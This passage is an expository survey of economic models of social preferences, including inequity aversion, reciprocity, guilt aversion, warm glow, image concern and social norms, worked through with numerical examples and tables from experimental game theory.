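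When proposers compete, as in Roth's experiment, beliefs about other people's preferences make no difference. Suppose two proposers both offer the responder $60 out of $100. Either can ensure he wins by offering slightly more. He then has more money on average than before and is ahead of his rival instead of behind him. This is true at every offer below $100, so they bid away the whole sum whatever their α and β.

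Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competitors can prevent an unequal outcome. They propose testing this by letting the winning proposer cancel the deal after the responder has accepted. A selfish proposer would never cancel, but an inequity-averse one might, so the responder could do better by accepting an equal split than the highest offer.

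Workers have a similar power because they choose how hard to work after accepting a wage. In the earlier gift exchange example, a worker who accepts $12 and supplies one unit of effort ends up $14 ahead of the employer. A second unit costs her $2 and earns the employer $10, which shrinks the gap to $2, so she supplies it if her β is above one sixth. She stops at two units because a third would put the employer $11 ahead. At a wage of $1, the employer is ahead from the start, and extra effort would only widen the gap. Inequity aversion can therefore explain why employers who face many applicants still pay good wages.

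### Social preferences in a whole economy

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, identify when concern for others has no effect on competitive markets with many goods. The condition is that preferences are separable, meaning that the way a person ranks the things she could consume doesn't depend on what others consume or can afford. Her utility then has the form

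Vᵢ(mᵢ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ, B),

where xᵢ is her own consumption and mᵢ(xᵢ) is its value to her without any social comparison. The symbol x₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's consumption, and B for what each person can afford. V must also rise with m, so that she always prefers more for herself when everything else stays the same.

Ann may bitterly resent her neighbour's wealth and still divide her own income between food and rent as before. Her preferences would violate separability if the neighbour's new car made her want to spend more on a car and less on food.

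If everyone's preferences are separable, prices and purchases are the same as in an economy of selfish people with the same tastes, so nobody can tell from purchases whether people are selfish, kind or envious. This applies to the Fehr–Schmidt model if m replaces money. It also shows why β must be below 1, since someone with a higher β might prefer to leave money unspent.

The theorem covers people who take prices as given and choose only what to consume themselves, so it doesn't imply that they would give nothing to charity. It also doesn't imply that markets serve kind or envious people as well as they serve selfish ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) describe a "hateful society" of two people who each put a weight of −2 on the other's enjoyment. If both consume goods worth 1 to them, each has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1, and both would be better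 off if they threw everything away. Neither does, because consuming less would only lower their own utility.

Such extreme hatred is unlikely. If people can always share extra resources in a way that benefits everyone, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing income and then leaving people to trade. But the outcome without redistribution may still be inefficient.

It is also less clear what being ahead means when there are several goods. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine that Eve spends a large income on apples, to which Adam is allergic. Adam doesn't want her apples, but he may envy her income, which he could have spent on pears.

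The result also has limits within the theory of markets. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, show that when outcomes are uncertain, people with social preferences typically don't behave as if they were selfish. With public goods, both demand and market outcomes also depend on people's concern for each other. Fehr and Schmidt add that much economic activity takes place between a few traders, inside firms or under contracts that leave many terms unspecified.

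### Three other ways to compare payoffs

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. (The letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition.) Fehr and Charness write this as

Uᵢ = f(πᵢ, πᵢ/Π),

where Π is the sum of everyone's payoffs. For any given payoff, a person in a group of n is happiest when her share of the total is 1/n. With two people this works much like the Fehr–Schmidt model, but a third person can make a difference.

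Suppose Ann gets $10 either way and must choose whether Ben and Cara get $15 and $5 or $10 each. Her share of the total is one third in both cases, so in the Bolton–Ockenfels model she is indifferent between them. In the Fehr–Schmidt model she prefers the three equal payoffs, because she dislikes both getting less than Ben and getting more than Cara.

Fehr and Schmidt argue that the rival model cannot easily explain punishment, because a contributor who wants a larger share of the total can get it by taking tokens from anyone and has no reason to single out the free rider. They also object to the model's assumption that very small departures from equality don't matter, which implies that a dictator who values money will always keep slightly more than half. Many dictators give exactly half.

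Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, reject the idea that people mainly want to reduce differences. They assume that people want a larger total and a better outcome for whoever has least:

Uᵢ = (1 − γ)πᵢ + γ[μ min(π₁, …, πₙ) + (1 − μ)(π₁ + … + πₙ)].

Here γ is the weight on the group's welfare, and μ divides that weight between the worst-off person's payoff and the total payoff. Someone with γ = 1 and μ = 1 would care only about the worst-off person, even if that meant losing all her own advantage.

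With two people, the person who is behind is the worst-off, so her only reason to help the other is to increase the total. Her utility is πᵢ + γ(1 − μ)πⱼ. When she is ahead, she also wants to help the other person because that person is the worst-off. If γ and μ are both one half, rescaling the weights on the two payoffs so that they add up to 1 gives σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4.

The Charness–Rabin model differs most clearly from Fehr and Schmidt's when helping someone increases inequality. Suppose Ann can choose 400 for herself and 400 for Ben, or 375 for herself and 750 for him. An inequity-averse person takes the equal split, because the alternative gives her less money and puts her behind Ben. Someone with Charness–Rabin preferences gives up the 25 if γ(1 − μ) is more than 1/14, because Ben gains 14 times what she loses. According to Fehr and Charness, half of the participants gave up the 25,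 though later studies with other groups have found more concern for equality.

If people cared only about payoffs in this way, they would never reject an offer in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin therefore add reciprocity to their full model, so that people can withdraw goodwill from those who behave badly.

The constant-elasticity form, which James Andreoni and John Miller used to describe their dictators, also makes the other person's payoff valuable at all times:

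Uᵢ = [(1 − w)πᵢʳ + wπⱼʳ]^(1/r).

The weight w measures concern for the other person, and the exponent r, which can't exceed 1, measures how readily the giver trades equality for a larger total. If r = 1, she maximizes the weighted sum of the two payoffs. As r falls towards minus infinity, she cares increasingly about the smaller payoff.

This form explains the partial gifts that the linear Fehr–Schmidt model rules out. When r approaches 0 and w is 0.2, a dictator with $10 gives away $2. If the experimenter then doubles every dollar she gives, she still gives $2, and the recipient gets $4. With a higher r, the doubling would lead her to give more, and with a lower r it would lead her to give less, because the recipient would need less from her to reach the same payoff. But someone with these preferences would never pay to make another person poorer, so the formula can't explain rejected offers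 or punishment.

### What people expect of each other

All these models describe what a person wants, but in most games she also has to guess what others will do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows how much even altruists' choices can depend on that guess. In one example, two players earn $1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $2 and the cooperator loses $2. Each player's utility is her own payoff plus λ times the other's.

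A player who is sure her partner will cooperate gets 1 + λ by cooperating and 2 − 2λ by defecting, so she cooperates if λ is at least one third. If she is sure her partner will defect, she gets −2 + 2λ by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so she cooperates only if λ is at least 1. When everyone's λ is between one third and 1, they may all cooperate or all defect, depending on what they expect their partners to do, so two equally generous groups could behave in opposite ways.

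In this example, though, universal defection would be hard to sustain. Suppose values of λ are spread evenly between one third and 1, and people expect 10 per cent of others to cooperate. About 14 per cent will then find it worthwhile to cooperate, and if people adjust their expectations to what they see, cooperation will keep rising.

Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own estimates. In the same game, someone with a λ of one half cooperates if her partner is at least two thirds likely to do so. If her best guess is 70 per cent but she cautiously acts as if it were 60, she defects. Hashidate concludes that cooperation requires confidence as well as altruism. This holds for these payoffs, but the paper's main numerical example uses different ones: a lone defector earns 10, mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An altruist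 in that game needs a λ of 1 to cooperate with a sure cooperator but only one ninth to cooperate with a sure defector, so pessimism about her partner should make her more cooperative.

This happens because simple altruists help most readily where help does the most good for the least cost. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $10, $6, $2 and $0, cooperating with a defector costs $2 and earns him $8, while cooperating with a cooperator costs $4 and earns him $6. Conditional cooperators are more willing to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector, and inequity aversion predicts their behaviour better. Here, a Fehr–Schmidt player cooperates with a cooperator if her β is at least 0.4, and never cooperates with a defector. Two players who meet that threshold will still both defect if each expects the other to.

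They can avoid this if one of them moves first and the other sees the choice. Even a selfish first mover will then cooperate if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the second mover will cooperate too, since $6 × ⅓ equals the $2 he would get from mutual defection. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments by Motoki Watabe, Nahoko Hayashi and their colleagues in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose at the same time, and second movers very often cooperated in return.

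## Repaying kindness and unkindness

A second mover who cooperates after her partner has cooperated may be repaying him, or she may simply dislike being ahead of him. Theories about the distribution of payoffs allow only the second explanation. In the theories that Sobel groups under intrinsic reciprocity, the weight λ the second mover puts on her partner's payoff can change with what he did, what he meant by it and what he expected her to do.

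### Why beliefs have to enter the utility function

Kindness can be impossible to judge from actions alone. *Reciprocity* (Battigalli, 2025) gives an example in which Ben can split $10 equally with Ann or let her decide who gets $9 and who gets $1. Letting her decide is generous if he expects her to take the $9, but greedy if he expects her to give it to him. Ann sees the same act in both cases, so to judge it she needs a belief about what Ben expects, called a second-order belief.

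*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) uses another example to show that no ordinary utility function can capture her reaction. Ann and Ben choose separately between the opera and a boxing match, and get nothing unless they meet. If they meet at the opera, Ann gets 2X and Ben gets X. If they meet at the boxing match, the payoffs are reversed. Suppose Ben goes to the boxing match. If Ann thinks he expects her there, she has no complaint and joins him. If she thinks he expects her at the opera, she sees him as giving up X to deprive her of 2X. In Rabin's model, when X is below 1, she then chooses the opera and gets nothing, so that Ben gets nothing either.

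Ben's action and the possible payoffs are the same in both cases, yet Ann strictly prefers boxing in one and opera in the other. A utility function that depends only on outcomes can't represent both preferences.

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had worked out the necessary mathematics in 1989. In their "psychological games", utility depends on beliefs as well as actions. In equilibrium, each player does the best she can given her beliefs, and everyone is right about what the others will do and what the others expect. Players can't choose their beliefs to make themselves feel better.

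### Rabin's prisoner's dilemma

Rabin measures kindness against a fair reference payoff. Take as given what Ann expects Ben to do, so that her own choice settles what he gets. His reference payoff is midway between the most she could give him and the least she could give him without waste. (An option is wasteful if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off.) Her kindness is then

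f = (what Ben gets − his reference payoff) / (the most he could get − the least he could get).

The least he could get now includes wasteful options. Kindness always lies between −1 and ½, and it is zero if her choice makes no difference to him. Each player maximises

Uᵢ = πᵢ + fⱼ(1 + fᵢ),

where fᵢ is i's kindness to j, and fⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. If fⱼ is positive, i gains utility by being kinder, and if it is negative, by being less kind. The 1 has no effect on i's choices. Rabin includes it so that bad treatment leaves people worse off even after they have taken revenge.

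Suppose two players earn 4X each if both cooperate and X each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6X and the other player earns nothing. When both expect cooperation, Ann can give Ben 4X by cooperating or nothing by defecting. Ben's reference payoff is 2X, so Ann's kindness to him is (4X − 2X)/4X = ½ if she cooperates and −½ if she defects. Ben's kindness to her is also ½. Her utility is 4X + ½ × 1½ if she cooperates and 6X + ½ × ½ if she defects.

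If Ann and Ben each expect the other to defect, Ann can give Ben 6X by cooperating or X by defecting. Ben's reference payoff is 3.5X, and each player's defection has a kindness of −½.

| Ann's utility | Both expect cooperation | Both expect defection |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4X + ¾ | −¾ |
| Ann defects | 6X + ¼ | X − ¼ |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if 4X + ¾ is at least 6X + ¼, so X can be at most ¼. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every X, because when Ben defects, Ann earns more by defecting too, which also hurts Ben.

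Simple altruism can't produce this pair of equilibria, because here too an altruist would help a defector more readily than a cooperator. In Rabin's model, Ann also stops cooperating if Ben is forced to cooperate, because he is then doing her no favour.

Rabin's model has two equilibria in this game and doesn't predict which will occur. He considers both realistic, since people sometimes cooperate but will defect if they expect others to. That is a fair defence in this game, but it means the prediction depends on beliefs the experimenter usually hasn't measured.

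Rabin also proves that every game has at least one equilibrium in which neither player is kind. Self-interest can lead people to be unkind to someone who is kind, but never to be kind to someone who is unkind, because in his model being kind always means giving something up.

### Why higher stakes weaken the motive

Rabin doesn't specify the units, so the threshold of one quarter has no meaning in dollars. The important point is that as X grows, the money at stake gets larger but the kindness terms stay the same size. Rabin expects most people to refuse 10 cents out of $1, and the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

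In his model of a monopoly, money quickly comes to matter more than fairness as the stakes rise. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is worth v to a buyer, who can punish an unfair price by refusing to buy. The highest price the buyer will pay in equilibrium is 2v²/(1 + 2v). If v is 1, the monopolist can charge at most 0.67, or two thirds of the product's value to the buyer. If v is 10, the monopolist can charge up to 9.52, or 95 per cent of that value.

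Fairness can still matter when large sums change hands. Rabin points out that markets consist largely of small transactions. *Fairness in Repeated Games* applies a version of his model to finitely repeated games in which the total stakes are large but each round's are tiny. It finds that players can cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, whereas self-interested players would defect throughout.

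### When one player moves first

Rabin's model covers two people who choose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, show a problem with applying it when one person moves first. Suppose Ben moves first in a prisoner's dilemma and Ann sees his choice. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. In one equilibrium of Rabin's model, Ann plans to cooperate even if Ben defects. Because Ben cooperates, she never has to carry out that part of her plan, and the model does not require her to reconsider it.

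Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore require players to update their beliefs after every move, to treat each move as deliberate, and to make the best choice at every point the game could reach. Once Ben has defected, Ann can no longer think him kind, so she defects too. Their utility function for two people is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Y kᵢ kⱼ,

where kᵢ is i's kindness to j, kⱼ is how kind i believes j is, and Y is the strength of i's wish to reciprocate. They measure kindness in money, as the difference between what one person means the other to get and the other's reference payoff.

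Battigalli points out that when Ann responds to Ben, each extra dollar she gives him raises her kindness by a dollar, so she chooses as if she put a weight of λ = Y kⱼ on his payoff. If Ben has cooperated, cooperating costs her 1 and gives him 2, so she does it if λ is above ½.

His kindness depends on what he expected her to do. If he expected her to cooperate, he meant her to get 1 when he could have left her with 0, so his kindness is ½ and she cooperates only if Y is above 1. If he expected her to defect, he meant her to get 2, so his kindness is 1 and she cooperates if Y is above ½.

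Someone with a Y of 0.8 would therefore cooperate if Ben expected her to defect, and defect if he expected her to cooperate. Neither expectation can be correct, so an equilibrium requires randomness. In this case, she cooperates with a probability of 75 per cent. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret this as a population in which three quarters of people in her position cooperate, rather than as one person choosing at random.

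It is believable that people feel more grateful to someone who helps them without expecting anything back, but less believable that someone would cheat a partner because he trusted her.

When both players have a Y above 1, Ben may cooperate, but there is also an equilibrium in which he defects. He thinks Ann expects him to defect and intends to defect in return, and he resents this enough to give up the 1 he could earn by cooperating. Yet her intention is only a response to his defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call such expectations self-fulfilling and find the cooperative equilibrium more plausible, but their theory doesn't rule out the hostile one. Battigalli describes a similar "miserable equilibrium" in an ultimatum game. The proposer considers the responder unkind for being willing to reject a greedy offer, so he makes that offer even though he knows she will reject it.

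Moving in sequence can also remove equilibria without kindness. In a centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game or pay $1 to give the other $2. If there are four turns, and the first player starts with $1 and the second with nothing, selfish players stop at once. But if the second player's Y is above ½, the only equilibrium is for both to continue to the end, where the first player has $3 and the second $2. By continuing, even a selfish first player can make a reciprocal partner see him as kind. Rabin's result that every game has an equilibrium without kindness therefore doesn't hold in this theory.

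Some theorists model people as repaying unkindness but not kindness. In one of Battigalli's examples, a supplier has made something for a buyer on terms that would leave each of them with $5. The buyer then demands new terms that leave the supplier with $1 and himself with $9. If she can withhold the product, a resentful supplier refuses, because refusing costs her $1 and him $7. If she has performed a service that she can't take back, refusing would leave him with $10, so she gives in rather than reward him. In an experiment by Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, suppliers refused in 14 of 37 cases of the first kind and none of 27 of the second. A supplier who merely disliked having less than the buyer would respond in the same way.

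### Choosing the reference payoff

All these results depend on a reference payoff that the theorist has chosen. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger admit that they have "no deep justification" for using the midpoint, but say that another intermediate value would not change the theory's general behaviour. Rabin similarly says that his general results hold for any reference payoff strictly between the highest and lowest efficient payoffs. Numerical predictions, such as the threshold of one quarter, would still change with the reference payoff.

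Rabin's method of dividing by the range of possible payoffs has stranger effects. Suppose Ann can give Ben $5.00 or $5.01, and would pay the extra cent herself. Giving him the cent has a kindness of ½, the same as giving him $100 when she could have given him nothing. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's version, its kindness is half a cent.

Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, question why Rabin leaves wasteful options out of the reference payoff but includes them in the range of possible payoffs. In his prisoner's dilemma, if Ann and Ben both cooperate, Ann's kindness is ½. If she could also have destroyed some of Ben's money at her own expense, leaving him with −4X, the range doubles and her kindness falls to ¼. It is odd that passing up a chance to hurt him makes her seem less kind.

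One dispute about the reference payoff concerns trust. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) analyses a game in which Ben can either end the game, leaving both players with nothing, or trust Ann. If he trusts her, she can return the favour, which gives them 1 each, or keep 3 for herself and leave him with −1.

Suppose Ben trusts Ann and correctly expects her to return the favour. Trusting her is then better for both of them than ending the game. That makes it the only efficient option, so Rabin's formula gives it a kindness of zero. Ann has nothing to repay, so she keeps the 3, and mutual trust can't be an equilibrium. Rabin noticed the problem in a similar game and suggested that people may have a separate wish to reward trust.

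Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this result by calling an option wasteful only if it is worse whatever the other player does. Ben does better by ending the game if Ann would keep the money, so ending it counts as efficient. The reference payoff is then ½, and trusting her is kind. Isoni and Sugden find this change psychologically unconvincing. They imagine a worker who reasons that her employer pays well only because he expects to profit from her extra effort, and that she is therefore free to act in her own interest too. They conclude that people who return trust are doing their part in an arrangement that benefits both sides, rather than repaying kindness, and that they do so as long as the other person does his part.

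In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) still prefer their definition of kindness to Rabin's, but they revise it because they accept that Isoni and Sugden found a flaw. Isoni and Sugden's imagined worker seems realistic enough to show that helpful acts and kind acts differ, although many workers may not examine their employer's motives so closely.

### Mixing outcomes with intentions

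Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, use an equal split as the reference point and support this with a survey of 111 students in Zurich. The students rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how kind it would be for another person to give them various shares of 10 francs. The average rating was −23 for a gift of 4 francs and 29 for a gift of 5. A gift of 2 francs was rated −72 when the giver could have chosen any division, and still −32 when he had no alternative.

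To allow for both influences, they multiply an outcome by an intention. When there is only one response to make, their utility function is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Y × I × D × R.

D is how much more i gets than j as a result of j's action, and is negative when i gets less. R is the amount by which i's response changes j's payoff. I is 1 if j acted intentionally and otherwise equals ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much i cares about unintended outcomes. In longer games, the last term is a sum over all of i's moves.

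Suppose Ben must give Ann either $2 or $4 out of $10. If he gives her $4, he is kind in Rabin's model and in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, because $4 is more than her reference payoff of $3. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, he is unkind if ε is positive, because she gets less than he does, but only slightly, because he could not have given her more.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who receives a share s below one half accepts with probability

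s / [Y × I × (1 − 2s)(1 − s)],

or always accepts if this is above 1. With a Y of 2, she accepts a deliberate offer of 10 per cent only 7 per cent of the time, and an offer of 20 per cent about 21 per cent of the time. If a random device makes the offers and ε is 0.2, she accepts the lower offer 35 per cent of the time and the higher one always.

In a more detailed version of the model, Ben's choice also counts as less unkind if the alternative would have left him with less than Ann. Keeping $8 out of $10 is less unkind if his only alternative was to give Ann $8 than if he could have split the money equally. This accounts for the difference between Sobel's two ultimatum games, which no theory based only on payoffs could explain.

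The model can also account for gifts in the dictator game, which the models of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger can't explain because the recipient has done nothing to repay. A dictator with εY = 2 gives away a quarter of the money. But the formula treats the dictator's lead over the recipient as an unintended kindness from the recipient, so the gift looks more like inequity aversion than reciprocity.

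Reciprocity differs from a dislike of inequality mainly in that it can lead people to reward or punish someone even when doing so doesn't reduce inequality. Falk and Fischbacher cite a centipede game by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which a quarter of players who reached the last turn passed the money on, although this left them with less than they would have had by keeping it, and less than the other player. Reciprocity can explain the choice as a reward for the other player's earlier generosity.

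Both of the later models measure kindness in money, which gives reciprocity more weight when the stakes are higher. If every payoff doubles, the value of money in the utility function doubles, but the reciprocity term quadruples because it multiplies one sum of money by another. With a fixed Y, people would become more willing to reject an offer of 20 per cent as the stakes rose. Rabin predicted the opposite, and Slonim and Roth's experiments in Slovakia support his prediction. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger acknowledge the problem with units and suggest taking the square root of the product of the two kindness terms, which would make the stakes irrelevant.

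### Judging the person instead of the act

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, object that models with equilibria in beliefs about beliefs are too complex for most uses and usually have many equilibria. They credit David Levine with a simpler approach. In his 1998 model, people respond to what sort of person the other is:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + [(aᵢ + h aⱼ)/(1 + h)] πⱼ.

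Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two people's own levels of altruism, between −1 and 1, with negative values for spiteful people. The number h, between 0 and 1, measures how much i cares about j's character. If Ann's altruism is 0.2 and h is 0.5, she puts a weight of 0.4 on the payoff of a generous person whose altruism is 0.8, and about −0.13 on that of a spiteful person whose altruism is −0.8. If the spiteful person offers her $1 out of $10, accepting gives her a utility of 1 − 0.13 × 9, or about −0.2, so she refuses.

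In practice Ann doesn't know Ben's type and has to guess it from what he does. A mean offer makes her think worse of him, but she learns nothing about him from an offer that a computer chose at random. Levine's model can therefore explain some of the same behaviour as a theory of intentions. Their predictions differ when people know each other well. In Levine's model, if Ann is certain that Ben is generous, one mean offer can't change the weight she puts on his payoff, although it might well make her angry.

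Cox and colleagues simplify further by dropping beliefs about intentions. In the simplest version of their model, Ann maximises her own payoff plus Ben's payoff multiplied by her emotional state. Her emotional state becomes warmer when his choice lets her secure more than some neutral amount, and it also depends on his status relative to hers. The model describes how she responds without working out what each expects of the other, but the researcher still has to decide what amount is neutral.

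People also repay one person's kindness by being kind to someone else. *Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) adds this indirect reciprocity to a model with altruism and inequity aversion. In the paper's experiment, receiving a gift from one stranger made people more willing to give to another.

Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel asked which conditions, or axioms, a person's preferences over her own strategies must satisfy for reciprocity to have a simple mathematical form, rather than proposing a formula for kindness. These preferences depend on how everyone expects the game to go, so she may rank the same two strategies differently when she expects friendliness than when she expects hostility. One condition is that if two strategies give the other player the same payoff, she prefers the one that gives her more. Under their conditions, she acts as if she maximised her own payoff plus λ times the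 other player's, where λ can change with the expected pattern of play.

The axioms justify the general form that the other models share, including Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's λ = Y kⱼ. The axioms don't determine what makes λ rise or fall, so a researcher who wants a prediction still needs a theory of kindness.

### Guilt at disappointing someone

People may care about what others expect without wanting to repay anything. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg modelled this as guilt aversion in 2007, with tipping as an example. In its simplest form, a guilt-averse person's utility is

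Uᵢ = πᵢ − G max(E − πⱼ, 0),

where E is what i believes j expects to get, and G is the strength of i's guilt. Suppose Ann believes her taxi driver expects a $5 tip. Each dollar she holds back saves her $1 and costs her G in guilt. If G is above 1, she tips exactly $5, and if it is below 1, she tips nothing. She never gives more than she thinks the driver expects, because a larger tip would not make her feel any less guilty.

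The driver doesn't need to have been kind to her. Isoni and Sugden stress that wanting to live up to someone's expectations is different from wanting to return his kindness, and the two motives can respond to expectations in opposite ways. In a trust game that Battigalli uses, Ben can end the game with $5 each or trust Ann, who then chooses between $10 each and $14 for herself with nothing for him, so sharing costs her $4. The table gives the smallest Y at which she would share out of reciprocity, in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, and the smallest G at which she would share out of guilt.

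| What Ann thinks Ben expected | Reciprocity: Y needed | Guilt: G needed |
|---|---|---|
| She would certainly share | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| She was as likely to share as not | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| She would certainly keep the $14 | 0.09 | No G is enough |

If Ann is reciprocal, she is more willing to share when Ben expected little, because trusting her was then more generous. If she is guilt-averse, she is more willing to share when he expected a lot, because keeping the money would disappoint him more.

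Guilt aversion has multiple equilibria too. If Ann is strongly guilt-averse and knows the driver expects $2, she tips $2, and if she knows he expects $5, she tips $5. This may explain why tipping customs differ from place to place. But the formula also implies that she would tip $50 if she thought the driver expected it, whereas a real passenger would probably ask whether he had any right to expect that much.

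Predictions about both reciprocity and guilt depend on beliefs that can't be inferred from choices alone. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger propose measuring these beliefs. In a 2000 experiment, Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy asked participants to guess what others would do and what others had guessed, and paid them for accuracy. Researchers can use such data to check whether each person's choice fits the utility function without assuming that everyone's beliefs are correct. But asking people what others expect of them may make them think about expectations they would otherwise have ignored.

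## Warm glow, social norms and moral duty

A passenger who tips out of guilt may just want to give the driver what he expects, without caring about his welfare. Several other explanations of generosity also leave out the recipient's welfare or make it only part of the motive. People may give because they enjoy it, want to look good, are following a norm or think it is right.

### The pleasure of giving

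In Becker's theory, an altruist gives a dollar less for every dollar the government takes from her to help the same person. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites studies from 1978 and 1984 that contradicted this prediction.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explains the discrepancy by supposing that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. Let xᵢ be what person i keeps, gᵢ her gift, and G the total that everyone provides, including the government. A pure altruist's utility is Uᵢ(xᵢ, G). Andreoni's giver has

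Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, G, gᵢ).

A donor who feels a warm glow values her gift both because it adds to total funding and because she gave it. A tax-funded dollar adds to the total but gives her no warm glow, so it can't fully replace a dollar she chose to give.

Suppose again that Ann has $100 and Ben has $20, and the government moves $15 from Ann to Ben. If Ann cares only about the warm glow of giving and always gives a fifth of her income, her gift falls from $20 to $17.

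| What Ann cares about, besides her own spending | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Ben has | $20 | $5 | $40 |
| Her own gift | $20 | $17 | $52 |
| Both | $20 | about $15 | about $50 |

(The last row uses the utility function 6 ln x + ln b + ln g, where b is Ben's money and ln is the natural logarithm. It is the sum of two functions that produce the first two rows.)

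In this theory, total giving also depends on who has the money. Andreoni shows that moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total, whereas under pure altruism such transfers often leave it unchanged.

Large charities provide the best argument for warm glow. Andreoni calculates that if donors cared only about the total given, the fraction of people who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. But the American Red Cross and National Public Radio have a great many small donors. Ann's $20 makes no visible difference to the Red Cross, but her pleasure in giving it doesn't depend on how many others give.

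The formula's weakness is that it doesn't explain why she enjoys giving. Andreoni mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives alongside warm glow, and any of them could make her own gift matter to her.

### Wanting to look good

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, separate a fixed pleasure in giving from the satisfaction that depends on what a good deed reveals about the person who does it. Let a be how much of the deed Ann does, which for giving blood is either 1 or 0. With some letters changed, her utility is

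U = (v + my)a − C(a) + p[w₁E(v | a, y) − w₂E(m | a, y)].

The intrinsic value, v, combines her concern for the result with any fixed pleasure in helping. y is the payment per unit of the deed, and m is how much she values money. C(a) is the burden on her in time, effort or discomfort.

The rest of the formula is about reputation. E(v | a, y) is how caring other people think she is, given what she did and what she could earn by doing it, and w₁ is how much she wants them to think she is caring. E(m | a, y) is how greedy they think she is, and w₂ is how much she minds. p is the visibility of the deed, which is higher if more people will hear of it or if they will remember it for longer.

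Payment can reduce good deeds in this model because observers can't tell whether a paid donor wanted to help patients or earn money. Suppose anyone who gives blood loses 11 units of utility, before any gains. Forty per cent of people are caring, with a v of 8 and no interest in money. Another 20 per cent have a v of 0 and value each dollar at 1 unit. The remaining 40 per cent have a v of 0 and no interest in money. Everyone gains half a unit for each unit of v that others think they have, and nobody minds looking greedy.

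Without payment, only the caring people give. Observers then know that donors have a v of 8 and other people have a v of 0, so giving improves a donor's image by 4 units. Her net gain from giving is 8 + 4 − 11 = 1.

Now the hospital offers $14, which attracts the people who want money. If all the caring people continued to give, they would make up only two thirds of donors, and giving would improve their image by 2.7 units. That is less than the 3 units they lose in other ways by giving, so they stop. Donations fall from 40 to 20 per cent of the population. Real donors may react similarly. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which a fee of about $7 made women much less willing to give blood.

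The unpaid case also has an equilibrium in which nobody gives. When everyone abstains, abstaining carries no special stigma. Even if observers took a lone donor for a caring person, giving would improve her image by only 2.4 units, again less than the 3 she would lose. Two towns with identical inhabitants could therefore have opposite customs.

Concern for image helps explain why charities offer lapel pins and plaques, and why typically less than 1 per cent of donations are anonymous. But publicity can also make a good deed look like showing off. If some people want approval much more than others do, observers become suspicious of visible generosity, which limits how much praise can increase giving.

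Bénabou and Tirole's formula can also describe how a dictator sees herself when her choice is anonymous. People often forget why they acted but remember what they did, so they may judge their own character by their past actions. In this reading, p reflects how likely Ann is to forget her motives. The theory can then apply to anonymous experiments, but it is also harder to refute, because hiding a choice from others no longer removes the concern for image.

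### Acting appropriately

To measure what people approve of, Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, define a social norm as a shared judgement of how appropriate each available action is. They give each action a a score, N(a), from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. A person's utility is

U = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where V is the value of the money she ends up with and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. The norm applies to the action, so two actions with the same payoffs can have different scores.

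Krupka and Weber measured social norms with a coordination game, in which people win by giving the same answer as others, because if they had simply asked for opinions, the answers might reflect private tastes. In the game, 199 people read about a dictator's options and rated each on a four-point scale. The researchers then picked one option at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. Raters therefore had to guess what the others would say, and a norm that everybody recognises gives them an answer to agree on. The scale had no neutral rating, since raters might have agreed on it just because it was in the middle.

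Some raters read about the standard dictator game with $10. Others read about a "bully" version in which each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final payoffs.

| Final payoffs (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
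| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

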